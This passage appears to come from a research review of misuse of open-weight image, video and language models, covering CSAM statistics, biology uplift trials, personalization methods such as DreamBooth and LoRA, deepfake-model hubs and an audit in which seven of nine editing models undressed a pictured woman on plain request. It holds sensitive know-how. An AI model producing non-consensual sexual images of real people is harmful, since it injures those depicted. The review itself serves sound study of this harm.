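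Traffic measures interest in these services. A visitor may make no pictures or many, and someone who visits three of the sites probably counts three times. Still, 24 million visits in one month strongly suggest that more than a few determined people wanted fake nudes. Most of what these sites produce presumably never gets reported, so hotlines learn of only a small part of the problem.

### Which models made the pictures

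None of these counts records which model made an image, which seriously limits their use as evidence about open releases. An IWF analyst decides whether an image is illegal and whether it looks synthetic. Identifying the software that produced it would require a separate investigation and is often impossible.

The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* makes the strongest general statement, that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated CSAM. It cites three sources but gives no percentage. The update deserves some weight because a large group of experts wrote it, but it reviews existing research and isn't a new measurement. Stephen Casper is in its writing group and is also an author of the paper by Kamachee and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent.

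Kamachee and colleagues tried to measure the equivalent for video. They searched Reddit forums and Civitai, a model-sharing website, for the ten most popular families of open video models, and counted each family's results for adult and other content separately. Wan 2.x, a family from Alibaba, accounted for 62 percent of the results for adult models on Civitai and an archive of it, compared with 41 percent of the results for other models. On Reddit, Wan and Stable Video Diffusion together made up 86 percent of the adult results.

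This is decent evidence that a few models dominate among open ones. It can't show that people use open models more than closed ones, because the study left closed models out. The study also uses all adult content as a stand-in for images of people who did not consent.

Some more direct evidence comes from what offenders have built. The IWF found subscription sites where users could choose among models of particular children and generate their own pictures, and some of these models were clearly based on known abuse victims. Somebody had to adapt a model to each child, which a mainstream closed service would be very unlikely to allow. But subscribers used a website that ran the model for them. Many nudification tools work the same way, so anyone counting images as "open" or "closed" would have to decide whether to classify them by the underlying model or by the service that ran it.

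CyberTipline data, if anything, make closed services look worse than open models. OpenAI filed about 75,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, second only to Amazon. As with DALL·E 2, it could count these cases because they happened on its own systems. Someone who runs an open model at home generates no report until a picture turns up on a company's platform. A careful company with good detection may therefore file many reports when the developer of a widely abused open model files none.

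Open models and their derivatives probably produced most of the AI-generated CSAM in the early years, since several kinds of evidence point to this and few offenders had a good alternative. The evidence does not support a specific percentage. It also does not establish whether open models still accounted for most of this material after the Grok episode, when a closed service produced sexualised images on a very large scale (see *Marginal risk: what open image models added to older tools and closed services*).

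### Why text left no comparable record

If a thousand people had used a downloaded language model in 2024 to write scam letters, plan a stalking campaign or look up how to make a poison, almost none of that misuse would appear in any statistic.

Misuse of text models went uncounted partly because it is harder to detect. An abusive image is itself evidence, and hotlines find such images because people share them. But nobody can reliably tell from the wording of a scam letter whether a model wrote it, and someone who has obtained instructions for a crime has good reason to keep quiet.

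When someone uses a text model to commit a crime, the crime may leave traces, but the police record it as a fraud or a poisoning. They record the model's role only if they search the suspect's computer, find the conversation and think it worth noting. With an open model, the developer has no log for them to check instead.

A less obvious reason is that nobody had the job of counting text-model misuse. When AI-generated CSAM appeared, the law already defined what was illegal, hotlines employed people to assess it, and American companies had a duty to report it. There is nothing similar for dangerous advice. Some numbers exist where text falls within an existing body's remit. NCMEC's 3,000 miscellaneous reports include grooming through chat, and the IWF has found chatbots on the open web that encourage users to act out the abuse of children. So at least part of the contrast between images and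 text reflects which institutions happened to exist in 2022.

Companies that run closed language models can see how people use them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published reports on misuse they found on their services, including by criminals and propagandists whose accounts they closed. For several years these reports were among the best public evidence that people misuse language models. But each company decides which cases to publish and can only describe what its own monitoring caught.

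The reports therefore cover closed models almost exclusively, but this doesn't mean that criminals prefer them. When a company closes someone's account and that person moves to an open model, the misuse may continue, but the company can no longer see it. Investigators can occasionally tell that an attacker used an open model, for instance because the attacker's program refers to it by name, but only if they can get hold of the program.

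Some kinds of text misuse are easier to see because the victims notice. *Lessons that carry over to open-weight language models* discusses the 2026 rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, which came to light this way.

### Uplift trials

Since researchers could not observe the misuse they feared most, they tried to measure how much a model would help with it. In an uplift trial, they randomly assign volunteers to do the same tasks with either a language model or only the internet. The uplift is how much better the group with the model does. The internet-only group provides a baseline, which the image counts lack.

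An early example is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, average scores were higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, so both could easily be due to chance. The study also scored only written answers, which do not show whether someone could carry out the experiments.

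Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the test in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on practical tasks that together resembled part of the process of producing a virus. They registered their plan in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the most flattering measure afterwards. The main measure was the share of people who completed the core set of tasks. It was 5.2 percent (about four people) in the group with models and 6.6 percent (about five) in the group that used the internet without them.

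So the models did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. That fits the argument in *Harm contained in the output and harm through information* that better information may change little when several hard practical steps remain. The models may still have helped, since the group with them did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture (keeping living cells growing in the laboratory), 69 percent of the model group succeeded, against 55 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a moderate hindrance) to 2.6 times (a large benefit).

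The trial's main weakness is that few people finished. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement in completion only if the true rate rises from about 7 percent to about 22 percent, so it could easily miss a doubling. In the earlier example of a five-step attack, better information raised the chance of success from 0.24 percent to 0.73 percent. A trial of that attack with 153 people would probably record one success at most, too few to show a difference between the groups.

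The participants were also novices using models from mid-2025, so the result is limited evidence about the present. Models have improved a great deal since then, and they may help people who already have laboratory skills much more than they help novices. But trial volunteers are given a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain.

The result is compatible with the stronger safeguards that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put on new models in 2025. The companies acted because they could not rule out that the models would help with biological weapons, and Hong and colleagues did not rule it out either. How to act on such a result depends mostly on whether one thinks developers must show that a model is safe or critics must show that it is dangerous.

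### Being measurable and being large

Abuse that produces pictures would have left more evidence than misuse of text even if the two had been equally common, so the amount of evidence is a bad way to compare the size of the two harms. People who cite the image record sometimes make this comparison when they argue that the harm from open image models is real while the harm from open language models is speculative. Their argument did fairly describe the evidence for several years.

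How much we can infer from a lack of recorded misuse depends on the kind of misuse. If an open language model had helped someone start an epidemic, people would have noticed the epidemic, though perhaps not the model's role in it, so the absence of such an epidemic is real evidence that this had not happened. But if open models had helped ten thousand people write more convincing scam letters, the available statistics would look much the same as if they had helped no one.

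Counts of past harm also reveal little about rare disasters. Suppose ten people a year attempt the five-step attack, and a model raises each one's chance of success by about half a percentage point, as in the earlier calculation. On average, that adds 0.049 successful attacks a year, or about one every 20 years. The record would probably stay empty for a long time, even if a single success would kill more people than any other misuse of AI. It would look the same if the model gave no help, so an empty record can't settle the argument for either side. A trial can estimate the change in the chance of success, but estimating how many people would try and how much damage they would do requires other evidence.

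## Personalization: how a general model came to target one person

In August 2022, Stable Diffusion could produce a passable likeness of a famous actress but not of a private individual. Personalization means teaching a model to reproduce a particular person from a few examples, or giving it a photograph of that person to work from. Researchers published the first personalization methods for this kind of image model that same month, for uses such as making pictures of one's own cat.

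### Why the base model knew only famous faces

An image model learns to connect names with faces from captions. A film star's name appears in the captions of thousands of pictures on the web, but a private person's name appears in few or none, or belongs to several people who look nothing alike. Models could depict even famous people poorly. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites an earlier test in which Stable Diffusion models readily made sexual images but were weaker at depicting particular named people.

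Describing a particular subject in words isn't enough for an image model to reproduce it accurately. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, showed people four photographs of an object and asked them to describe it, in up to 12 or up to 30 words, so that an artist could recreate it. An image model given these descriptions produced the right sort of object but missed the finer details. Faces are presumably harder still, because people tell them apart by small differences they can't put into words.

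### Teaching the model a new subject

Gal and colleagues' solution, textual inversion, adds one word to the model's vocabulary. An image model's software converts each word of a written request into a vector, a list of numbers that represents it. Gal and colleagues made up a word and searched for the vector that would make it mean the subject of three to five photographs. As in ordinary training, the model predicts the noise in a photograph, here with a caption such as "a photo of" followed by the new word. The software adjusts the vector to reduce the error, leaving the model's weights unchanged, and repeats this thousands of times. Afterwards the user can put the new word into any sentence.

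A single vector can hold only limited detail, and the method captured the general look of a thing better than its exact shape. It also took about two hours on two data-centre processors. Gal and colleagues noted that personalization could help people forge images of "non-public individuals", but thought their method did not yet preserve identity well enough for this to be a concern. A stronger method appeared the same month.

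*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned the model itself on three to five photographs of a subject, all with the same caption, such as "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for a string of characters so rare that the model associates almost nothing with it. Fine-tuning ties the string to this particular dog. The word "dog" lets the model use what it has already learned about dogs, including how they look from behind. In a test on five subjects, leaving out the noun cut the likeness score from 0.744 to 0.303.

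When the subject is a person, the photographs likewise supply the face and the base model supplies everything else, including a naked body if its training data contained enough nude images. The person does not need to have posed for anything similar.

Training on so few pictures can damage the model's general knowledge. *The Big Data Myth* (2023) describes the risk that a model learns to draw one person and forgets the general concept of a person. Ruiz and colleagues dealt with this by having the original model generate pictures of ordinary dogs before fine-tuning, and then training on those as well. With the notation slightly simplified, fine-tuning minimises the average of

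w‖x̂(αx + σε, c) − x‖² + λw′‖x̂(α′x′ + σ′ε′, c′) − x′‖²

Here x is a photograph of the subject, c is its caption, and ε is random noise. The numbers α and σ set how much of the picture and the noise go into the mixture. x̂ is the model's attempt to recover the clean picture, so the expression before the plus sign measures how badly the model reconstructs the subject. The expression after the plus sign, the prior-preservation term, measures the same error on x′, one of the model's own pictures of an ordinary dog, with the plain caption c′, "a dog". The weights w and w′ depend on the amount of noise, and λ sets how much the prior-preservation term counts. A model that turned every dog into the user's dog would have a large error on that term.

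The term made pictures meant to show random members of the class look less like the training subject, lowering their similarity score from 0.664 to 0.493. It also slightly reduced the likeness in pictures of the subject itself. In a comparison using Stable Diffusion, people judged DreamBooth's picture the better likeness 68 percent of the time and textual inversion's 22 percent. Training took about five minutes on one data-centre processor.

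Ruiz and colleagues tested their method on 30 objects and pets. When they discuss misuse, they mention only images that might mislead viewers, not sexual ones. By September 2022, Stable Diffusion users had the face-copying tool that Kamachee and colleagues describe.

### Small files and home computers

Fine-tuning a whole model produces a new file as large as the original, which is awkward to store and share. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, had already solved this problem for language models. Much of a model consists of matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and learns only a change to it, written as the product of two thin matrices:

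W′ = W + BA

If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 numbers. In an adapter of rank 8, B has 768 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 768 columns. Each contains 6,144 numbers, for a total of 12,288, or about 2 percent of the number in W. Multiplying B by A gives a full 768 by 768 table, so the adapter can change every number in W. But it can't change them independently, because it reduces the layer's 768 inputs to eight numbers before computing its output.

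Hu and colleagues found that such a restricted change was often enough, probably because the model already had most of what the new task required. With the language model GPT-3, they reduced the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The smaller file, called an adapter, doesn't work without the base model, but anyone who has that model can add it.

LoRA also works on image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that making an adapter for a real person takes as few as 20 images, about 15 minutes and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which an expensive home computer has. The DreamBooth paper reported needing fewer photographs and less time, so LoRA's main advantages were cheaper hardware and files small enough to share easily. Someone who downloads a finished adapter doesn't need any photographs of the person.

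### One photograph and no training

Gal and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that a trained encoder could replace their two-hour search. An encoder is a program that converts a picture into numbers another model can use. *DreamTuner* (2023) used an encoder with a single reference image, but still relied on a few steps of fine-tuning to improve the likeness.

Identity adapters require no training by the user. The developer trains an image encoder once, on pictures of many people. The encoder can then process a photograph of someone new and pass a description of the face to the image model, along with the written request. *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), a survey of the field, lists FastComposer among the methods that use an image encoder and need no fine-tuning.

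The image-editing models of 2025 and 2026 are even simpler to use. The user supplies a photograph and an instruction such as "put her on a beach". The model can keep the face largely as it is in the photograph, so it doesn't need to learn the person's appearance. Some video models can similarly animate a single photograph. Cui and colleagues report that one picture is now enough to make fake nudes and fake sexual videos.

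| Method | Photographs | Preparation for each new person | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion (Gal and colleagues) | 3 to 5 | about 2 hours | two data-centre processors |
| DreamBooth (Ruiz and colleagues) | 3 to 5 | about 5 minutes | one data-centre processor |
| LoRA adapter (Hawkins and colleagues) | as few as 20 | about 15 minutes | home computer with 24 GB of graphics memory |
| Identity adapter or photo editing | 1 | none | home computer, or a website that runs the model |

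The number of photographs needed rose before it fell, though the rows are only roughly comparable because the papers judged their results by different standards. The skill required fell more clearly. Each training method requires someone who can collect a set of pictures and run the software. With a nudification website, the user uploads a photograph and pays, in some cases as little as six cents an image, according to Cui and colleagues.

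People who want to do more themselves can learn from others. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) studied an anonymous forum thread devoted to fake nudes. Of 172 named users who posted such images, 71 had first appeared in another role, usually chatting. Of those 71, 40 had been in contact with someone who taught techniques before they posted their first image. This doesn't prove that the teaching led them to start posting images, and named users wrote fewer than 5 percent of the posts. Others simply post a photograph and ask someone else to make the fake.

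### Who is targeted

Training an adapter to depict a classmate takes about as much work as training one to depict a film star, but far more people want the film star's. If a thousand people download an adapter that took 15 minutes to train, that is less than a second of training per user. Hardly anyone else wants an adapter of a classmate, so whoever wants one usually has to train it themselves. One would therefore expect shared adapters to depict mostly celebrities, and private people to become common targets only once a single photograph was enough to produce a likeness.

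Cui and colleagues' data fit this fairly well. They collected 41 days of posts, from January to March 2026, on a public board where people request fake nudes. They counted anyone with over 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity. Their software identified 24,105 sexual images and videos made with AI, and classed 55.8 percent of them as showing non-celebrities. Of 16,876 requests, 74.8 percent were for non-celebrities. But 98.6 percent of the sexual adapters of specific people that users shared were of female celebrities. SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model with many such adapters, accounted for 36.4 percent of the fully synthetic images of celebrities and 18.2 percent of those of non-celebrities.

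Cui and colleagues describe this as a shift, since earlier studies had put the share of non-celebrities at 4.7 percent. That comparison is weak, because the best-known earlier study looked at a website that allowed only celebrities. Cui and colleagues also treat every explicit AI-generated image on the board as a fake of a real person, so an invented woman would count as a non-celebrity. The software they used to separate celebrities from everyone else was right for 88 of the 100 images checked. If all its errors were in the same direction, the true share of non-celebrities could be about 44 percent.

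The requests are better evidence, because people usually attach a photograph of the person they want undressed. But the requests don't show how many requesters knew the target. Some certainly did, or were expected to. Several of the people fulfilling requests asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester, and at least one accepted only private individuals as targets.

Medeiros and colleagues got almost the opposite result. In the thread they studied, between June and November 2025, users asked for celebrities in 6,098 posts and for private people in only 190. But the researchers' software read only the text, and a request for a private person may consist of a photograph and the word "please", with nothing to identify her. The study counts 17,702 image requests, so at least 11,400 have no recorded type of target. People also used the thread to swap adapters and techniques,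 and one would expect celebrities to dominate in such a place. The study is good evidence that hobbyists still mostly target famous women, but it doesn't show that private women are safe.

Evidence from outside the forums suggests that the targets tend to be private people. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2.2 percent said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. That is about 350 people, hardly any of whom can have been famous. The figure may include people who were mistaken, and it misses victims who never found out. Medeiros and colleagues cite reports of pupils making sexual images of classmates at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023, with at least 600 identified victims. The safety report adds that abusers use such images against their partners.

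The photographs are easy to get. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a study of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes perpetrators taking everyday pictures from victims' social media accounts and notes that they can also use a profile image from a messaging app. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that an abuser once needed a real intimate picture but can now fabricate one from public photographs. So a woman can no longer protect herself by never taking such a picture.

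Private people, such as classmates and colleagues, appear to have joined celebrities as common targets rather than replaced them. Celebrities still made up 44 percent of what Cui and colleagues found, and software that undressed women from a single photograph existed before Stable Diffusion (see *Marginal risk: what open image models added to older tools and closed services*). One-photograph methods probably contributed more to the targeting of private people than the training methods of 2022 did.

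### Who makes the images

Evidence about the makers is much scarcer. In *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI, mostly recruited from communities that forbid NCII. Three still disclosed making it, though one retracted this during the interview. Their targets included people they knew, celebrities and strangers. They used nudification services, face-swapping and fine-tuning, and tricked closed services into making what they wanted. Their reasons included sexual gratification, boredom, status in a community and money, and some maintained that they had harmed nobody.

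Three out of 28 is not a reliable estimate of how common this is, because the participants were volunteers and anyone who had made NCII had good reason to hide it. The interviews are more informative about skill. Only three of the 28 had any formal education in AI, although 11 had some programming experience. One moderator described newcomers who "know absolutely nothing" and come to learn.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) reviews other research, which finds that money is a leading motive but also records curiosity, revenge and the wish to demean or silence someone. A person who wants revenge on a private woman has usually met her and is unlikely to be an AI hobbyist. The most important effect of the easier methods was probably to give people who already had a motive the means to act on it.

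### Legitimate users and closed services

The same methods have many legitimate uses. Ruiz and colleagues made pictures of a dog in the style of famous painters. Gal and colleagues taught a model a new word for "doctor" that produced a more diverse set of people. Two of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed were sex workers who used AI to make more pictures of themselves, which is consensual sexual content of a real person.

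Fine-tuning works the same way whether the photographs show the user or a colleague, and the resulting file doesn't record whether the person agreed. Mink and colleagues write that no technical method can prevent NCII while still allowing AI to generate images of people. It would therefore be unreasonable to blame the published methods alone, or to treat everyone who uses them as a suspect. The narrower complaint against open weights is that when the model runs on a home computer, nobody else can ask whose face it is. OpenAI, by contrast, could reject uploaded photographs with realistic faces in 2022, although this also turned away people who wanted to edit pictures of themselves.

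Closed services have since begun to accept photographs of people, and some have checked them badly, so someone with one photograph of a person no longer needs an open model to make sexualised images of them. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Grok was already popular with people who make fake nudes. It accounted for 12.9 percent of all mentions of models in the 2025 thread that Medeiros and colleagues studied, slightly more than Stable Diffusion's 11.7 percent, though mentions don't measure how many images each model produced. On the board that Cui and colleagues studied, they saw only a few cases of people tricking general-purpose services that restrict such content.

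## Model hubs and the harm done by derivative models

Someone who wants to make images of a film star doesn't need to train an adapter, because somebody else has probably uploaded one to a model hub, a website where people share models and adapters. The two most important hubs here are Civitai, which specialises in image and video generation, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models of every kind.

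### From developer to user

Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a developer such as Stability AI or Alibaba trains and releases a base model, and hubs distribute it. Modifiers download the model, fine-tune it or train adapters for it, and upload the results to a hub, where other modifiers can build on them. Other people build applications, such as nudification websites, that run one of these derivative models. Anyone with some technical skill can skip the application and download a model directly.

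In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) looked for image models whose uploaders advertised them for purposes that major hubs prohibit or restrict. At the application stage, they found 1,102 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used such models, and two companies that ran 3,930 of them as online services that other people's software could use.

People specialise generative models mostly through add-ons that modify an existing model. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected data on about 232,000 items published on Civitai between November 2022 and January 2025. Adapters and similar add-ons made up 94 percent of the items, and complete models made up 4 percent. One of the 30 most popular add-ons had a name that advertised undressing people, and users had downloaded it about 363,000 times.

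A developer who tests only the base model therefore learns little about the models people will run. Wagner and Cetinic prompted the ten most downloaded complete models on Civitai with just the word "woman" and then just "man". Although neither prompt mentioned nudity, the models mostly drew the women nude, and they often drew the men in professional clothes. Two original Stable Diffusion models showed a similar but weaker bias. The experiment was small and used a single random starting point.

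Few developers of open video models seem to test them for sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports on ten popular open video models and found only one that described tests for this. A second developer mentioned such tests in an email. None reported testing what its model could do after fine-tuning.

The claim that most abuse with open models involves derivatives is still an inference from what people upload and download, because the hotlines' counts don't show which model made each image.

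### Counting the models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues made the most thorough count of models built to depict real people, which they call deepfake models whether or not the images are sexual. They collected data on every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai up to December 2024. Users had downloaded these 34,439 models 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 downloads each. Four-fifths were also tagged "LoRA".

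The term "celebrity" was used loosely. More than 1,000 of these models had tags linking the person to Instagram, and one of those people had fewer than 10,000 followers. A fairly small group of 2,804 accounts uploaded the models. Half of the accounts shared only one model each, and one account uploaded 975.

Hawkins and colleagues searched both hubs for models with "Stable Diffusion" or "Flux" in their names. (Flux is a newer family of open image models, first released in August 2024.) They excluded rarely downloaded models and classified the remaining 15,349 by name and description. About 2,080 were models of real people, and 96 percent of those depicted women. All but about 200 of the models of real people were on Civitai. They made up 7 percent of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29 percent of the Flux variants, so the practice was growing with the newer model.

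The researchers also compared the hubs' rules. Civitai prohibited sexual or suggestive pictures of real people on its site but not models that could produce them, so an uploader who chose harmless example pictures broke no written rule. Hugging Face forbade publishing content without the consent of the people in it, but none of the model descriptions they examined there mentioned consent.

All of these figures come from metadata, because the researchers chose for ethical reasons not to generate images and so could not check what any model produced. Only 46 of the 34,439 models had the tag "nsfw" ("not safe for work", the usual label for sexual material), although 4,998 had the tag "sexy". The low "nsfw" count is weak evidence of innocent use, because the site's rules gave uploaders a reason to avoid the word. The download figures don't show how many abusive images people made, since one download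 can lead to thousands of images or to none. The count of models also depends on uploaders' tags and misses everything that people shared privately. The metadata is still a good measure of the public supply of such models, but it shows interest in them only roughly.

Wagner and Cetinic reached a similar number with a different method. In January 2025, 33,804 add-ons on Civitai, or 15 percent of the total, had a "person of interest" flag in the site's data. They used three language models to identify the people these add-ons depicted, kept the cases in which at least two models gave the same name and country, and merged duplicates, which left 8,243 people. This figure is closer to a count of people targeted than the number of add-ons is, but it omits most private individuals because language models can rarely identify them.

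Wagner and Cetinic also report that the share of "NSFW" images on Civitai rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent in December 2024. They seem to count everything above the site's mildest rating, which would include revealing clothing and some violence. The figure also doesn't separate images of real people from images of invented ones.

### Paid requests

In 2023 Civitai introduced "bounties", which let users who couldn't find the model they wanted describe it and offer a reward in the site's own currency. Others then competed to supply it. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that at least one early request was for a model of a private person with no significant public presence online.

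For *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer collected 4,847 of these requests, dating from October 2023 to January 2025. They confirmed that 323 asked for a real person, 289 of them for a woman. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual. The true number may be higher, because the software that sorted the most explicit requests used only their titles and descriptions.

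Few of the requests were openly sexual, but others could still lead to pornography. Of all the requests, 62 percent were for LoRA adapters, which their owners can reuse. Someone who requests an adapter of an actress and attaches only harmless pictures can later combine it with a pornographic model at home.

Users could not check whether the people pictured in requests had consented. When some questioned one request, the poster replied that the example pictures showed their wife. Nobody else on the site could verify this, and the woman had no way to confirm it or to refuse.

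In August 2024 Civitai banned requests for depictions of real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests stayed on the site. Civitai also had a notice telling users to respect the person depicted and make only non-sexual images. It appeared on 86 percent of the non-sexual requests for real people, but on only 58 percent of the sexual ones.

Sexual requests of all kinds paid only $6 on average, though some requesters apparently paid extra outside the system. Larger businesses used the hubs mainly to advertise. Wang and colleagues traced one group of 668 models across three hubs to a service that made models to order and had completed 914 commissions.

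### How far Wan dominates sexual video

Video models reach users through the same hubs. As described earlier, Kamachee and colleagues found that a few open families, led by Alibaba's Wan 2.x, account for most of the search results for sexual video content. But on Civitai, Wan accounted for 94 percent of the sexual videos they counted and 91 percent of the other videos, so its lead in sexual video may mostly reflect its general popularity. Reddit gives better evidence that users prefer Wan for sexual video in particular, since its share of results in sexual forums was two and a half times its share in general ones. However, Stable Video Diffusion was slightly ahead of Wan in the sexual forums.

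Search hits are a crude measure. A post complaining that a model is useless for pornography counts as much as one recommending it, and an adapter nobody uses counts as much as one used by thousands. The measures can also disagree widely, as they do for LTX-Video, a less popular family. Its share of sexual models on Civitai and an archive site was more than twice its share of other models, but on Reddit its share of results in sexual forums was about one twenty-fourth of its share in general forums. The data therefore don't support a precise ranking.

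### The ban of May 2025

Civitai abruptly changed its rules in 2025. This created something like a natural experiment, because researchers can compare the periods before and after a change they did not arrange.

The pressure came largely from payment companies. In April, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped people from earning money with content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It still lost its card processor, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that card payments were due to stop on 23 May. Also in May, Civitai banned all models of real people, citing the payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. That July,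 a smaller hub, Tensor.Art, restricted sexual and celebrity models for similar reasons, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes.

Users had begun moving models before the full ban. Wang and colleagues saw a sudden mass migration to an archive site on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. The archive mostly stores descriptions of models and links to copies elsewhere. By July, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

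A few accounts seem to have done much of the uploading. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that a journalist easily found the models with a public search tool. One was for making sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance. It had been on Hugging Face for almost five months, so it must have been there before Civitai's ban. Hugging Face replied that its team was always working to identify such content and asked people to report it. After Transformer sent a list of links, Hugging Face removed some of the models but left others up and did not ban the most active uploaders.

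No one seems to have directly measured how the ban affected the number of abusive images. The 5,000 re-uploaded models are about 15 percent of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai five months earlier. So most did not reappear in that collection, but they may exist elsewhere, and the people saving models may have started with the most popular ones.

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues found only 935 models advertised as depicting real people across eight hubs, including the archive. This count can't be compared directly with Hawkins and colleagues' 34,439, because Hawkins and colleagues collected everything with a particular tag, while Wang and colleagues searched by keyword and would have missed models whose uploaders disguised their purpose. Still, so low a count also suggests that such models are less openly available than they were in 2024.

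*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* comes closest to measuring an effect on the images themselves, though it concerns two other events of that spring. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, a federal ban on publishing intimate images, real or fake, without consent. A week later, a large website for sexual deepfakes shut down. The researchers followed three other forums until September, using the forums' sections for other kinds of pornography to estimate how much activity their deepfake sections would have had without these events. Actual activity stayed at or above the estimate on all three.

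Civitai's ban came during the same period, so it evidently did not stop people from posting fakes on these forums. But the study can't isolate the ban's effect. Some of the increase probably came from users who moved from the closed website, so total posting could have fallen even as the three remaining forums grew. The increase on one of those forums also began before either the ban or the closure.

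The ban most likely made it harder for casual users to find a ready-made model of a particular person, but made little difference to people who already had a collection of such models.

### The audit of Hugging Face

A year after the re-uploads, Bouchaud and Semenzin audited Hugging Face's "Spaces" for the non-profit AI Forensics (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). Spaces are web pages where anyone can run a model without installing anything.

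They first collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, nearly 500 in all, and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3 percent showed any sign of checking the output for forbidden content, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture. Reading a Space's code would miss any safeguards built into the model itself.

Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest. They gave each model a picture of a clothed woman, generated with AI to avoid harming anyone, and asked in plain words for an undressed version, without using any tricks. Seven of the nine complied. The sample is small, but these models were behind the tools that a visitor would see first.

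Finally, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, with nothing to suggest a sexual purpose, and recorded what visitors asked for. The Spaces always returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A language model classified the requests, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

They classed 73 percent of the 1,081 requests as sexual. About 650 of these, or 83 percent, were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, who was a woman in 95 percent of cases. About 50 of the sexual requests, or 6.7 percent, involved a minor. Recognisable public figures appeared in only 3.6 percent of all requests, which is consistent with the evidence that tools needing only one photograph mostly threaten private people.

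Bouchaud and Semenzin are too confident in calling 73 percent a lower bound on the grounds that they did not advertise the Spaces for sexual use. To protect privacy, they recorded nothing about who sent each request, so one persistent visitor could account for dozens. People who get an error message may also rephrase and try again, and those who want sexual images may be more persistent than those who want to remove a background. It is also unclear how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people. The result is still strong evidence that sexual use is common, but it doesn't establish what share of all image editing on Hugging Face is abusive.

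The main source for the company's response is a letter on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), which draws on reporting by *WIRED*. Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some creators of editing tools had adopted and promised to work on it, but said that filtering requests or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. In the letter, dated 30 July 2026, Senator Margaret Hassan asked the company to reply by 20 August, explaining that limit and stating how many tools capable of making NCII it had found and how many it had removed.

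Even if the company is right about filtering every request, it could test each tool once and restrict those that undress people. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automates this testing and has already identified such Spaces on Hugging Face. Testing would not catch every misuse, but it would identify tools that comply with a plain request.

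### Host or promoter

Hugging Face has 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces, nearly all uploaded by users. A hub of that size can reasonably argue that it can't inspect everything in advance and should instead act when someone reports a violation. Most of what it hosts has nothing to do with sexual images. Bouchaud and Semenzin write that they are not accusing Hugging Face of being the source of the tools.

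Kamachee and colleagues argue, however, that hubs foreseeably amplify the harm when they don't look for abusive models themselves. Drawing on work by the platform researchers Gorwa and Veale, they hold the developer responsible for creating a model and the hub mainly responsible for making it accessible. On this view, a hub contributes to the harm by making a harmful model easy to find, even though it didn't train the model.

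Wagner and Cetinic go further, arguing that Civitai encouraged people to make models of real individuals by letting users reward creators with its currency and by running a leaderboard for those who made celebrity models. Given these features and the paid requests, it is hard to describe Civitai in 2024 as a neutral host.

Civitai did act against material involving children. Hawkins and colleagues report that the site had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM and was removing five to ten models a month, and they found no models there designed to produce photorealistic images of minors. The site was therefore able to moderate proactively, but chose not to try this for models of adults until the payment companies intervened.

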